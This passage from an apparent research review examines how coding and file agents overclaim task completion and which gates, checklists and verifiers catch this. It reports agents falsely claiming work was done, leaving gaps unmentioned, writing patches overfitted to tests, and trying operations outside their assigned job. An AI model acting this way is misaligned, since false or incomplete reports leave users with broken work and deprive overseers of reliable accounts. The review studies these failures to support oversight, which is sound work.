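Bhardwaj and colleagues call a gate vacuous if it passes when the thing it checks is missing. They found 47 such gates in their own catalogue, all in code that had already passed review. One was supposed to catch invented legal citations, but it built its search pattern from a list of known sources, so it never examined invented cases from sources not on the list. They describe a second flaw, self-attestation, in which the gate applies a strict rule to a value that the worker supplied. Requiring the file to exist fixes only the first flaw. To fix the second, the gate has to get the value from somewhere the worker can't change.

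To estimate how often their gates accepted bad work, the researchers deliberately damaged finished work and ran the gates on it. After repairs, the gates accepted none of 209 damaged versions, but those same versions had guided the repairs. When the researchers tried a new kind of damage without changing the gates further, the gates accepted 23.3%, slightly more than the b = 0.2 in the earlier retry calculation. Other gates would have a different rate. Even a gate that is independent in this sense can share the work's mistakes if the same model produced both, because both can reflect the same misreading of the request.

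### Reading back the real state

When an agent's work changes something outside the project's files, a check can look at that change directly. Orzechowski, Słota and Kitowski (2026) did this in *When the Consumer Is an Agent* for a live data service that spreads files over several independent sites. They asked agents to copy a file to a named site or delete a file from every site. Changes take time to spread, so a copy request can succeed before the file reaches its destination.

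Before each run, an operator sets a completion condition and a 30-second deadline. For a copy, the condition is that the file at the destination has the expected number of bytes. A separate program with read-only access to the service checks the condition every three seconds until the deadline. The agent never sees these readings. If the condition is met in time, the program releases the agent's completion report. Otherwise, it withholds the report and either waits longer or has the agent try again, for at most three cycles. The missed deadline stays on the record.

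Seven models did each job eight times. The researchers also ran a version of the copying job with the transfer slowed so much that meeting the deadline was impossible.

| Job | Without the gate: missed the deadline | Of those, reported complete | With the gate: accepted as complete | Of those, later contradicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy a file | 23 of 56 | 21 | 56 of 56 | 0 |
| Copy a file, slowed transfer | 56 of 56 | 37 | 53 of 56 | 0 |
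| Delete a file | 16 of 56 | 12 | 50 of 50 | 0 |

(In six planned deletion runs with the gate, the researchers could not set up the starting state and left them out.)

Without the gate, the false-claim rate q was 21/23, or 91%, for ordinary copying and 12/16, or 75%, for deletion. Of the 21 false reports about copying, 20 came after the agent had read some part of the service's state. In six of them, the agent saw nothing at the destination but still reported success. In five, it assumed the file had arrived because the transfer had been submitted successfully, and in four, it mistook the parent folder's total size for the file's. Another five copies arrived, but after the deadline, which many users would count as a smaller error.

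Checking the state only once, when the agent reports, isn't always enough either. A program that did this wrongly accepted only one copy but nine of the 16 missed deletions.

Later observations contradicted none of the 109 accepted copies or 50 accepted deletions, but these results are consistent with true contradiction rates of up to 3.4% for copies and 7.1% for deletions. The observations also tested the same condition as the gate, so a corrupted copy with the right number of bytes would pass both.

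The gate also got more work finished, because it caught failures that the agent could then repair. In ordinary copying, 29 of the 56 runs failed at first and succeeded after another attempt or a longer wait. The gate added 5–17% to the model bill for the two models whose costs the researchers recorded.

None of this made the agents more likely to report their failures. In a separate comparison without the gate, Orzechowski and colleagues told the agents the exact condition and deadline and instructed them to keep checking. Missed deadlines fell from 23 to 8 in 56 runs, which raised p from 59% to 86%, but the agents still reported six of the eight failures as complete. Better instructions mostly raised p, and the user still needed the gate to identify false reports.

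In a coding task, the same approach would mean reading the pull request after a push, or querying a live service for the version of the code it is running. These checks would have caught the misdirected push and the outdated "healthy" result described earlier.

### Requirements nobody wrote down

All of these checks need someone to state a condition first. The user in the invoice example asked for a new argument and updated callers. The code should also show yen amounts without decimal places and issue refunds in the currency of the original invoice. If nobody wrote these rules down, the agent can update all twelve callers, pass every held-out test and still send a Japanese customer a bill with decimal places in the yen amount. Maintainers reject some changes that pass every test, partly because they know of requirements that the tests don't cover.

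Checking the end state also doesn't show how the agent reached it. In the file service, agents tried 117 times to use operations outside their job, including 64 attempts to set a standing rule as another way to place files. Such a rule could put the right file in the right place and then keep moving others. The completion gate would have accepted the result, but a separate restriction on which operations the agents could use blocked the calls.

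## Does splitting the work make the final report more accurate?

Splitting the work can make more of an agent's "done" reports true without making the agent more candid, because report reliability R rises whenever the agent finishes more. To separate the two effects, an experiment must vary how the work is split and check both the work and the report. Smyth and colleagues ran such an experiment as a second part of OverclaimBench, but their agents read files rather than editing them. A brief search found no similar experiments on code edits.

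### With and without subagents

The experiment used three Claude models, three GPT-5.6 models and the same five file-review tasks as before. Each model did each task 20 times with subagents required and 20 times with subagents forbidden, for a total of 1,200 runs. The folders and prompts were identical except for one instruction, which all the agents followed: either give subagents substantial parts of the review and combine their findings, or do the whole review without them.

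It matters whether researchers or agents decide when to delegate, because agents may choose to delegate on particular tasks. In the main OverclaimBench runs, where agents could choose, Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Fable 5 together falsely claimed full coverage in 55.8% of their incomplete reviews when they had used subagents and 74.1% when they hadn't. When the researchers imposed the choice, delegation no longer appeared to make the agents more honest; the combined rate for these two models was 65.8% with subagents and 62.6% without.

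Agents got more of the reading done with subagents, touching an average of 97.3% of the files, compared with 86.9% without. They also reported more of the planted defects, averaging 69.6% with subagents and 49.9% without. Each cell in the table gives the result with subagents forbidden, then the result with subagents required. Each model had 100 runs per condition.

| Model | Touched every file | Incomplete, claimed full coverage | Incomplete, misleading (omissions included) | R, explicit claims only | R, omissions included |
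|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 26 → 43 | 45 of 74 → 34 of 57 | 45 → 48 | 37% → 56% | 37% → 47% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 72 → 94 | 21 of 28 → 5 of 6 | 21 → 5 | 77% → 95% | 77% → 95% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 43 → 78 | 37 of 57 → 18 of 22 | 37 → 22 | 54% → 81% | 54% → 78% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 39 → 78 | 44 of 61 → 14 of 22 | 58 → 20 | 47% → 85% | 40% → 80% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 25 → 36 | 30 of 75 → 15 of 64 | 70 → 64 | 45% → 71% | 26% → 36% |
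| GPT-5.6-sol | 53 → 76 | 30 of 47 → 12 of 24 | 45 → 24 | 64% → 86% | 54% → 76% |
| All six | 258 → 405 | 207 of 342 → 98 of 195 | 276 → 183 | 55% → 81% | 48% → 69% |

(As before, R assumes that the agent claimed full coverage in every complete run.)

R rose for all six models on either count. Fable 5 is the clearest case. Its claims of full coverage became much more reliable because it touched every file in 78 runs instead of 43, even though its false-claim rate q rose from 65% to 82% of incomplete reviews.

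Across all six models, the odds that a claim of full coverage was true rose by a factor of 3.3. The rise in the completion rate p, from 43% to 67.5%, accounts for a factor of about 2.8. The fall in explicit overclaims, from 60.5% to 50.3% of incomplete reviews, accounts for the other 1.2. This fall doesn't show that the reports became more candid, because when omissions also count as misleading, the share of incomplete reviews with misleading reports, q, rose from 80.7% to 93.8%.

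In the Claude family, the share of incomplete reviews with misleading reports rose from 65% without subagents to 88% with them, a statistically significant increase. All of the misleading Claude reports without subagents were explicit overclaims, while some of those with subagents were omissions. In the GPT family, the share started at 95%, so it had little room to rise, and ended at 98%. The share of explicit overclaims fell from 57% to 37%, as the GPT models more often left the gap unmentioned instead of claiming there was none.

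A user would still have good reason to prefer reviews with subagents. Of 600 reviews with subagents, 183 had misleading reports, compared with 276 of 600 without. Incomplete reviews also left fewer files untouched, about 8% with subagents compared with 23% without, judging by the coverage averages. But a user who gets an incomplete review is less likely to find out from the report if the review used subagents. Reports disclosed the gap in 12 of the 195 incomplete reviews with subagents (6%), compared with 66 of the 342 without (19%).

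### Where the candour went

The comparison among incomplete runs doesn't establish that delegating makes an agent less honest. Smyth and colleagues assigned the conditions, so the counts over all 600 runs are a fair comparison. But the incomplete runs with delegation are the ones that stayed incomplete despite the subagents' help, so they may be a different mix from the incomplete runs without delegation.

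Sonnet 5's results show how much this could matter. Without subagents, it left 74 reviews incomplete and disclosed the gap in 29 of them. With subagents, it left 57 incomplete and disclosed the gap in 9. If it would otherwise have disclosed the gap in all 17 of the reviews that subagents helped it complete, 12 disclosures should have remained, and the difference between 12 and 9 could easily be chance. That assumption is extreme, but the tasks do differ in how often agents disclose gaps, and these counts combine all five tasks.

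On the other hand, there's a reason to expect splitting to make reports *more* candid. Suppose three subagents share the invoice change, with four callers each. Each finishes its share with probability s, and when it falls short it claims to have finished anyway with probability q. The main agent reports "all callers updated" unless at least one subagent admits a gap. With k subagents, the share of incomplete jobs that it reports as complete is

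((s + (1 − s)q)ᵏ − sᵏ) / (1 − sᵏ)

With s = 0.7, q = 0.5 and k = 3, the false-claim rate for the whole job is about 41%, compared with 50% for a single subagent. The rate is lower because when two subagents fall short, one admission is enough to show that the job is unfinished. But the main agent can easily undo this advantage. If it drops half of the admissions when it combines the summaries, the rate rises to about 68%.

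If the subagents had reported gaps in their work as reliably as the agents working alone, and the main agents had passed on every reported gap, disclosure should not have fallen from 19% to 6%, leaving aside the change in which runs stayed incomplete. Some subagents may have overstated what they read, or some main agents may have left a reported gap out of the one-page brief. A main agent may also have never assigned certain files, in which case each subagent could truthfully report that it had finished. The published totals don't distinguish between these possibilities, and each would need a different fix.

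An agent working alone has a record of every file it opened, while an agent that delegates sees mainly what its subagents send back. If a subagent wrongly says it read everything, the main agent may have no evidence that contradicts the claim.

A careful main agent can say where its information came from. In one of the main OverclaimBench runs, Fable 5 reviewed a cloud system's configuration with one subagent. In its report, Fable 5 named the parts it had read itself and the parts it had delegated, and said it had checked the subagent's major findings before including them. One of those findings was the disabled fraud alarm, the only planted defect. The trajectory shows that the two agents together read every line.

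### From shared reading to split edits

The experiment's results apply only partly to code changes. Its subagents returned their findings to the main agent without a check, whereas work decomposition normally includes a check after each step. For example, a search for leftover calls in the billing module would find any that a subagent had missed, regardless of what the subagent reported. The review tasks had no such check, so the results apply best to splitting work without checks.

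Edits also leave more evidence for a check to find. If an agent forgets to update a caller, the old call is still in the code. Reading a file doesn't change the folder, so if an agent skips a file in a review, only the trajectory shows it.

The experiment compared some delegation with none. It didn't vary how finely the agent divided the work, so it doesn't show whether ten small steps would produce a more accurate report than three large ones. Using subagents also doesn't always mean splitting the edits. When Lyu and colleagues allowed GPT-5.6 Sol to delegate on long software projects, it started between 4 and 20 subagents per run, but in 29 of 30 runs the subagents wrote no code. Comparing those reports with reports from single agents would provide little evidence about splitting edits, because one agent wrote nearly all the code in both.

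### Claims that nobody checks again

Every split makes one agent or session rely on an account of what another did. Yang and colleagues warn that false claims can pass into later steps this way.

Developers provide little evidence about relayed subagent claims. The warning about Claude Opus 5 mentioned earlier comes from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model. Anthropic had another of its models, Claude Mythos 5, compare a draft of the card's alignment section with the company's internal discussions. Mythos 5's review criticised the draft for not covering how Opus 5 behaves when it directs other agents, and cited internal reports and "preliminary measurements" suggesting that Opus 5 can relay subagents' claims to users without verifying them. Anthropic called the review broadly reasonable and said it planned to analyse such settings in future. The passage doesn't give a rate for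 how often Opus 5 relays unverified claims.

The same card reports a substantial improvement in how often Opus 5 discloses its own bad or lazy work. The automated audit had limited coverage of multi-agent settings, so that improvement may not extend to work the model delegates. Anthropic also says the later Mythos 5.1 is less likely than earlier models to falsely claim it has completed a task, but a model could improve in that respect and still accept its subagents' reports too readily.

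The same thing can happen without a subagent during compaction, when Claude Code condenses a long session into a summary. *Compaction as Epistemic Failure* (2026) describes a case from July 2026. A script was supposed to send a series of queries to an outside service and save the answers in a file. The first two queries succeeded and their results appeared on the screen, but a time limit stopped the script before it could save anything.

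When a command ends, it returns a number called an exit code, and zero normally means success. This script returned 143, which means something told it to stop. The summary still listed the two queries as completed and gave their results. A new session on a different model treated those results as confirmed data, and so did a separate chat with Claude when the user mentioned them. When someone finally opened the file, it contained only 11 failed attempts, presumably from another run, since the stopped script had saved nothing.

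The two results in the summary had appeared on the screen, but the summary recorded them as work the agent had finished. It also left out the exit code, the only detail that would have prompted the next session to check the file. Smaller steps wouldn't necessarily help here, because each query was already a small step and both had succeeded.

The paper describes only four cases, all from one user over two days. Only the first involves a killed command. The other three follow the same pattern: a database synchronisation had silently failed for twenty days while the model called the system operational, the agent mentioned a lookup function but never ran it, and a list of files was weeks out of date. Anthropic doesn't document compaction in enough detail to show whether the summary routinely ignores exit codes. The cases show that such an error can happen and spread, but not how often it does.

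### Lists that start at "failing"

One way to prevent these errors is to keep the state of the work in a file instead of in the agent's memory. Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* describes two problems that arose when agents built web applications over many sessions. Some agents tried to build everything at once and ran out of context halfway through a feature, so the agent in the next session had to guess what had happened. Later in a project, an agent starting a new session would see that much of the application was already built and declare the job done.

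Anthropic's remedy starts with a first session that writes no features. It expands the user's request into a list of everything the application should do, which came to more than 200 items for a copy of Anthropic's own chat website. Every item starts out marked as failing. Later sessions make progress feature by feature, and each leaves behind a progress log and a saved version of the code. An entry for the invoice example might look like this:

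```
{
  "description": "A refund uses the currency of the original invoice",
  "steps": [
    "Place an order in yen and send the invoice",
    "Refund the order",
    "Check that the refund is in yen"
  ],
  "passes": false
}
```

The list helps because every item is marked "failing" by default, so an item that nobody has touched is still visible. In an ordinary work report, an item the agent never mentions looks the same as one that needed no comment. The list therefore reveals some omissions without relying on the agent to be more forthcoming. In the delegation experiment, 85 of the 183 misleading reports with subagents were omissions. A list of all the files, each marked "unread" by default, might have exposed many of them.

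The other 98 reports explicitly claimed full coverage, and a list helps much less with those. An agent that falsely writes that it read every file can also mark every file as read. The "10 of 10" checklist that Tang and colleagues found was a false claim of this kind, since the feature failed as soon as the developer tried it. According to *Effective Harnesses for Long-Running Agents*, a third-party summary of Anthropic's post, the design addresses such false claims by including test steps in each item and having the agent carry them out in a real browser, as a user would. Agents using this method still have trouble with parts of the browser that the automation tool can't easily detect, such as pop-up alerts.

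Whether the list can be trusted depends on who changes "false" to "true". If the agent does it, the mark is only the agent's claim about that item. Anthropic stored the list as JSON, a strict data format, because its models were less likely to overwrite it than a list in ordinary text. But the conference organiser AI Engineer notes in a talk summary that the format doesn't prevent destructive edits. A stronger version would let only an independent gate, like the one Bhardwaj and colleagues propose, change the mark. Even then, the list wouldn't show whether any necessary work had been left off it.

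Anthropic's evidence for these designs is a set of worked examples. Anthropic's follow-up post describes a system in which one agent builds an application in stages and another checks each stage. Before coding each stage, the two agents agree in writing on what will count as done (one stage had 27 criteria). With Claude Opus 4.5, a single agent asked to build a video game maker produced one whose games didn't respond to the controls. The staged system produced one whose games could be played, at more than twenty times the cost. It also had a planner that turned the one-sentence request into 16 features, so the two runs differed in much more than whether the work was split.

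When Opus 4.6 came out, Anthropic dropped the stages because the newer model could stay coherent through a long job without them. It kept the planner and a single check at the end. Both decisions concerned the quality of the finished application, and Anthropic's post compares only what the agents built. It therefore gives evidence about whether splitting the work improves the application, but not about whether it makes the final report more accurate.

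*Software Delegation Contracts* (2026) ran a controlled test of setting terms in advance. In 64 runs on small software tasks, agents received either an ordinary prompt or an explicit contract covering the task, the agent's authority and what it had to hand back. Reviewers who didn't know which kind each agent had received made 192 assessments. The contracts made the returned work easier to review but not more correct. They also increased the time taken by 38% and the amount of text the models processed by 13%. Easier review should make overclaims easier to find, but the test didn't measure whether the agents' claims were true.

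### What the next session needs to know

A progress log can also be accurate and leave out what matters. *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much agents omit when they report as they go. The agents worked on 37 real bug reports in four stages: investigate without editing, fix the bug, test and report, and assess the remaining risk. After each stage, the researchers extracted facts from the full record of the run and turned them into questions. A model then answered each question twice, once from the reports the agent had written so far and once from the full record.

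The model answered 92.7% of 4,799 questions correctly with the full record, but 52.0% with only the reports. The agents themselves answered 93.6% when asked directly, so most of the information was available to anyone who knew what to ask. In one run on Django, a web framework, the agent noticed a problem that it didn't convey in its progress reports. Under certain settings, a user who changed their password and then visited from another device could get a server error instead of being logged out.

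Missing facts accumulated even with a report after every stage. The average number of facts that a reader couldn't recover from the reports rose from 9.4 after the first stage to 22.3 after the last, and 18.9 of these dated from earlier stages. Even when the repair had passed hidden tests, a reader of the final reports answered 57.1% of the questions, compared with 91.9% for a reader of the full record.

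Many of the facts behind these figures are details that no supervisor would want, but the gap was still about 36 points on questions that two models both judged relevant to supervision. A report can also score badly without containing any false statements. Every agent worked in the same four stages, so the study can't show whether one report at the end would have preserved more or less.

Its most practical result concerns what to write down. Two human annotators looked at 195 of the lost facts, and each found that the largest group (55% and 59% by their respective estimates) consisted of things the report had mentioned without enough detail to be useful. In a follow-up test, adding a bare mention to the report made no measurable difference. Adding evidence from the record raised the share of correct answers by about 19 points over a bare mention. (The researchers chose the evidence with the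 correct answers in hand, so an agent writing notes for an unknown reader would gain less.)

This fits the main proposal in *Compaction as Epistemic Failure*, which is that summaries should keep each command's exit code and separate what the agent saw from what it verified. A progress note for the invoice change could do both:

```
Verified:
- billing: 5 calls updated, saved, billing tests ended with exit code 0
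Seen but not confirmed:
- checkout: 3 calls updated; tests printed "3 passed", then timed out (exit code 143)
Still to check:
- search for old calls outside billing and checkout
```

This note shows an agent starting a new session that it has to rerun the checkout tests and search the remaining folders. The summary "8 calls updated, tests pass" omits both tasks. The paper reports no test of its proposal. The agent also still writes the note, so it can put an item under the wrong heading. But a claim listed under "verified" with its exit code is easier to check against the trajectory than a general assurance.

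## Does it help to make the agent justify each edit?

Making the agent account for every edit sounds stricter than asking for a progress note after each stage. But "justify" can mean three quite different requirements, which would work like this in the invoice example:

- The agent writes a reason for each edit. For a call in the billing module, it might write, "`send_invoice` now needs a currency, so this call passes the order's." It writes eight such reasons, and all eight are true.
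- The agent has to gather evidence before it may edit. A program looks up the callers of `send_invoice` and blocks the edit until the agent has opened all twelve. The agent can still forget to update four of them, but it has at least seen them.
- Somebody who hasn't seen the edit works out the reason for it. A second model reads the request and the record of the agent's searches, concludes that the agent meant to update twelve calls, and compares this with a diff that changes eight.

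Gathering evidence first and reconstructing the reason could both expose the four missing edits, but written reasons cover only the edits the agent made. Most experiments on these methods score the finished code, not the agent's report, so they give evidence about the completion rate p but not the false-claim rate q.

### Looking before editing

An agent that has read only `send_invoice` can write a plausible edit to it without knowing who calls it. ECLoop, the system proposed in *Preventing Premature Commitment in Coding Agents with an Evidence-Conditioned Execution Layer*, tries to stop the agent at that point. It sits between the agent and the project's files. The agent can read, search and run diagnostic commands freely, but ECLoop can hold back edits to source code and the submission of the finished patch. It works like this:

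1. A language model reads the issue and an outline of the project, then writes conditions such as "inspect the callers of the function before editing it". It doesn't have to know yet which function that will be.
2. A program ties each condition to specific code, using the project's syntax, its class hierarchy and a call graph (a map of which functions call which). It discards any condition it can't tie to something checkable. Some conditions have to wait until the agent proposes an edit, because only then does the program know whose callers to look up.
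3. As the agent works, the program converts each command and its output into a record of what the agent viewed, searched, changed or ran. Fixed rules then mark off the conditions that this record satisfies.
4. The program adds the conditions that remain open to the model's next request.
5. When the agent proposes an edit or a submission, the program checks the conditions that apply to that action. If any remain open, it holds the action and tells the agent what is missing. After three holds on the same target, it lets the action through and logs the open conditions.

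If U(a) is the set of open conditions that apply to action a, the action normally goes ahead only when U(a) is empty. For the invoice change, one condition might look like this after step 2 (the example is constructed):

```
checked before: an edit to send_invoice
applies to:     place_order in checkout.py, a caller
requires:       a command that displayed this code
satisfied:      no
```

The last line changes only when the code appears in the trajectory, whatever the agent says it has checked. Even then, the agent may misunderstand the code or fail to update the call. A call graph can also miss callers in Python, where a program can choose a function by name while it runs.

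The researchers tested ECLoop on all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, with two models and two agent programs.

| Agent program | Model | Solved without ECLoop | Solved with ECLoop | Newly solved | Newly failed | Change in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mini-SWE-agent | GPT-5-mini | 56.2% | 68.0% | 68 | 9 | −12.1% |
| mini-SWE-agent | MiniMax-M2.5 | 75.8% | 80.6% | 33 | 9 | −6.2% |
| Codex | GPT-5-mini | 40.4% | 50.8% | 68 | 16 | −5.4% |
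| Codex | MiniMax-M2.5 | 74.8% | 79.8% | 35 | 10 | −1.4% |

The gains range from 4.8 to 11.8 percentage points. GPT-5-mini gained more points, but it also had more unsolved tasks to begin with. ECLoop reduced the number of unsolved tasks by 17% to 27% in every configuration. It also used slightly fewer tokens, apparently because the agent spent less time pursuing bad edits. With mini-SWE-agent, the few new failures came from runs in which the agent kept proposing the same action until it had used up the three holds, then went ahead with a wrong patch.

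To find out which parts matter, the researchers removed them one at a time on 100 tasks with GPT-5-mini. The full system solved 68, and the agent alone solved 47. Without the power to hold actions, ECLoop solved 58. It also solved 58 when a summary in ordinary language replaced the structured conditions, so telling the agent what to look at was less effective than conditions a program could check. (With one run on 100 tasks, a difference of ten is suggestive but not conclusive.)

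If q stayed at 0.8, ECLoop's gain in p would raise the share of true "done" reports from about 62% to 73% for GPT-5-mini in mini-SWE-agent. Nobody scored the reports, so we don't know whether q changed. Reviewers might still be able to use ECLoop's log to check them. For example, the log could show that an edit went through with four callers unopened, even though the agent reported reviewing every caller.

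The conditions are weaker evidence of thoroughness. The same model writes them and does the work, so it may overlook a requirement both times. If the issue is vague, the conditions may leave out something important. The issues in SWE-bench Verified are clearer than many real requests because people checked each one before including it.

### Blocking and advising

ECLoop's conditions differ from task to task. Meng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *EVIACT*, use the same three gates for every task, and their gates mostly test what the agent has produced:

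- Before the agent writes a patch, a program uses the log of a failing test to select three pieces of code, and the agent may edit only those.
- Before any tests run on the patch, it must apply cleanly and compile.
- Before the system accepts the patch, the tests for the bug must pass, followed by the project's other tests.

If the tests for the bug keep failing, the system goes back and selects code again. This happened in about 15% of tasks on SWE-bench Lite, a collection of 300 small bug fixes, and the system then solved 24% of those tasks.

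EviACT suits bug fixes better than changes like the invoice one. The shop's decision to sell abroad doesn't make any existing test fail, so someone would first have to write a failing test. The limit of three pieces of code is also tight for a change that involves a function and its twelve callers.

To compare enforced rules with advice, Meng and colleagues ran a version that performed every check and showed the agent the results but never blocked anything. With the model DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the agent solved about 68% of the SWE-bench Lite tasks with no gates, 72.7% with the advisory version and 81.0% with the gates enforced. Over repeated runs, it solved 42 tasks only with enforcement and 11 only with advice. This agrees with the ECLoop result, where holding actions added about ten points beyond showing the agent what was missing.

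Enforcement still depends on what the gates test. Two of the researchers read 100 patches that had passed every gate and the benchmark's own tests. They judged 78 correct and 12 overfitted to the tests, for example by hard-coding the expected behaviour. They couldn't decide about the other 10. An agent could describe one of the 12 overfitted patches as a complete fix and cite three passed gates as evidence.

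### Describing a patch without knowing the request

A reader who knows what a patch is supposed to do can easily believe it does that, even when it doesn't. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Independent Patch Verification for Coding Agents with a Bidirectional Reconstruct-and-Verify Framework*, try to avoid this by withholding information. After the agent finishes a patch, their system, RETRACE, reconstructs the reasoning behind it along two paths.

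On the forward path, a model receives the issue and the record of the agent's investigation, but not the patch. It writes out the evidence the agent relied on, the reasoning from the issue to a repair, and the repair the agent intended. Li and colleagues withhold the patch because the model could otherwise use the finished code to fill gaps in the reasoning and justify earlier decisions. If the agent never established that a function was at fault, the reconstruction should show that gap.

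On the backward path, the model receives the patch and the surrounding record, but not the issue or any restatement of it. It describes the problem the patch seems to solve. RETRACE compares this description with the real issue and returns one of three verdicts: same, partial or different.

Finally, RETRACE compares the patch with the repair reconstructed on the forward path. It then either submits the patch or gives the agent a list of specific changes to make to the code, the reasoning or both. After each revision, RETRACE repeats the backward path and the comparisons until it accepts the patch or reaches its revision limit.

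Suppose the backward path starts from the eight updated calls. If the model writes, "Invoices from billing and part of checkout did not pass a currency", comparing that with "update every caller" should return "partial". But the model might instead write, "Callers of `send_invoice` did not pass a currency", which matches the request and leaves the four missing calls unnoticed. The forward path has a better chance of catching them if the agent's search listed all twelve callers, because that list is part of the evidence. If the agent searched only one folder, neither path is likely to catch them.

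In mini-SWE-agent, RETRACE raised the share of SWE-bench Verified tasks that GPT-5-mini solved by 7 points, to 63.2%. With MiniMax-M2.5, the gain was 3.6 points, to 79.4%. On a random sample of 120 tasks with GPT-5-mini, the agent solved 60 alone, 68 with either of RETRACE's two paths, and 73 with the full system. The two paths helped the agent solve partly different sets of tasks that it had failed alone.

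RETRACE and ECLoop come from overlapping groups of researchers and report the same baseline scores, so their results can be roughly compared. Gathering evidence before the edit raised scores more than reconstructing the reason afterwards, by 4.8 points with GPT-5-mini and 1.2 points with MiniMax-M2.5. The 1.2-point difference amounts to six tasks and could easily be noise.

Both papers also tested Self-Refine, in which the same model reviews its own patch against the issue and revises it up to three times. In mini-SWE-agent, this slightly reduced the number of tasks solved with both models. In OpenHands, another agent program, it increased the number. On the same 120 tasks, GPT-5-mini solved 45 alone, 64 with Self-Refine and 68 with RETRACE. So most of that improvement came from giving the agent another look at its work, and withholding information added at most four tasks. With MiniMax-M2.5,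 the counts were 75, 77 and 84, so RETRACE had a larger advantage over Self-Refine.

RETRACE's verdicts might also help a user decide whether to believe an agent's claim that it is done, if they are right often enough. Li and colleagues measure how many tasks the agent solves after revision, but not how often a wrong patch gets a "same" verdict. With MiniMax-M2.5, 103 of the 500 final patches were still wrong. If most of those received a "same" verdict, the verdict would add little to the agent's own claim. RETRACE also shares a weakness with ECLoop, which is that the same model does the work and checks it.

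### Asking the agent to defend its diff

Agents sometimes change code unnecessarily. Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026), in *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, measured this for 18 models running in GitHub's Copilot command-line program. They took 6,728 patches that had solved their SWE-bench Verified tasks and split each into units, which are blocks of neighbouring changed lines. They reverted one unit at a time, reran the task's tests, and counted the unit as unneeded if the tests still passed.

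In their example, a function called `parse_date` raises an error on empty text when it should return nothing. Suppose an agent fixes this, but also adds a check on the input's type, adds a debugging message and renames a variable. The test fails only when the fix is reverted, so only one unit in four is needed.

On average, 11% of the code units in real patches were unneeded, compared with about 14% in developers' own patches. Under a stricter standard, which also compares how the code behaves, developers' patches had the smaller share. When Goel and colleagues tested the unneeded units with extra inputs, 89% of them changed what the program did, for instance by hiding an error. A work report that describes only the requested fix omits these changes.

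How much unneeded code a model writes has little to do with how many of these tasks it solves. Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash each solved about 81%, but Sonnet left 0.34 unneeded code units per task and Gemini left 1.23.

The researchers then gave each model the issue and its finished diff, and asked it to justify every block and drop any it couldn't. They used a related model where the original was unavailable. This is the most direct test of per-edit justification so far. They compared this method with pruning by tests, in which a program reverts a unit whenever the agent's own tests and the project's existing tests still pass without it. For both methods, a unit counted as needed if the task's tests required it or if the developer's fix changed the program's behaviour in the same way.

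| | Agent justifies or drops each block | Program prunes with tests |
|---|---|---|
| Patches covered | 6,345 | 2,495 |
| Code units removed | 1,238 of 13,729 | 863 of 5,060 |
| Removed units that were unneeded (precision) | 65.7% | 46.3% |
| Unneeded units that it removed (recall) | 35.5% | 67.3% |
| Patches that still solved the task | 98.2% | 89.1% |

Many runs had no suitable tests to prune with, so the methods covered different sets of patches and the columns aren't strictly comparable. Still, the agents' self-audit was clearly more cautious. It removed fewer units, broke fewer patches and missed almost two thirds of the unneeded code.

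An accepted justification is also weak evidence that a code unit is needed. Before the audit, 2,291 of the 13,729 units, or about 17%, were unneeded. This is higher than a per-patch average because patches with many units contribute more of the unneeded ones. In the audit, the models accepted a reason for keeping each of 12,491 units, but 1,478 of those, or about 12%, were unneeded.

One explanation is that the agent had treated the unneeded code as part of the solution from the start. Goel and colleagues traced each code unit to the step that wrote it, and 83% of the unneeded code came from steps in which the agent was applying its intended fix. Only 154 of 3,987 unneeded units came from exploring or debugging. An agent can justify an extra safety check much more easily than a forgotten debugging message.

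Pruning with tests has a different weakness, which is that it can remove needed code that no test runs. In the invoice example, suppose no test runs one of the eight calls that the agent updated correctly. When the program reverts that edit, the tests still pass, so it keeps the old call, which will now crash. Most of the needed code that pruning removed was code that neither the agent's tests nor the project's tests ran. Removing only the units that both methods rejected avoided most of the damage (98.3% of patches still solved the task), but found only 27% of the unneeded code.

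Asking an agent to limit its edits before it starts may help more than auditing them afterwards, at least on small tasks. *When Models Edit Too Much* (2026) added the words "but keep as much of the original code as possible" to requests to repair a single function. This reduced over-editing in all 50 settings and slightly raised the share of correct repairs in 40 of them. Goel and colleagues cite other work in which similar prompts barely helped on whole projects.

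All of this concerns edits that shouldn't be there. Goel and colleagues analysed only patches that had solved the task, so their data can't show whether an agent that has to justify its edits would report that a job was unfinished.

### Whether the stated reason drove the edit

An agent can give a sound reason for an edit that isn't the reason it made the edit. The self-audit gave the model its diff and the issue, but not the run in which it had made the edits, so it could only justify them by interpreting the code afresh, much as an outside reviewer would. Asking for the reason when the model makes the edit gives it more information, but the reason it writes still may not be what produced the edit.

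The best evidence of a link concerns the reasoning text some models produce while they work. *From Faulty Claims to Incorrect Patches* (2026) connects faulty claims in that text with defects in the final patch. When the researchers corrected one key faulty claim in a single message before submission, the agent fixed the linked defect in 89.0% of cases, with a median revision of 13 lines. They take this to confirm that the faulty claim caused the defect.

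That is plausible, but the correction also gives the agent true and relevant information about the code, which it might use to repair a defect whatever the cause. Testing a message that pointed to the defective lines without mentioning the claim would help separate the two explanations. The 89.0% figure also applies only when somebody has already found the right claim to correct, and finding it may be most of the work.

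The reasoning text can include details that a polished justification would leave out. The paper mentions hedges such as "Probably exact", which show that the agent was unsure of something and never checked it, and statements such as "tests won't check", which show that it was writing code to pass the tests. A reviewer who found "tests won't check checkout" in the trajectory of the invoice change would know to inspect the checkout code. But some developers don't make their models' reasoning text available, and checking stated claims can't catch a defect when the agent never stated the belief behind it.

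The paper therefore recommends testing what a claim predicts. If the agent says a function returns an empty list for unknown customers, the checker should run the function with an unknown customer. If the agent says the user wanted only the billing module changed, the checker should reread the request. The checker can then use the agent's reason to decide what to test, and it matters less whether the reason accurately describes the agent's thinking.

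### What a good explanation does to the reader

Written reasons are also supposed to help people judge the code, but the evidence that they do is weak. Kaufman (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, tested 86 Python programmers on assertions, which are lines stating a condition that should hold when the program runs, such as `assert currency in ("EUR", "JPY")` (a constructed example). The programmers judged correct assertions with 74% accuracy but incorrect ones with only 49%, and they were about equally confident in both cases. Explanations in ordinary language brought no overall benefit but apparently did no overall harm either, so the result is stronger evidence against relying on explanations than it is evidence that they mislead people.

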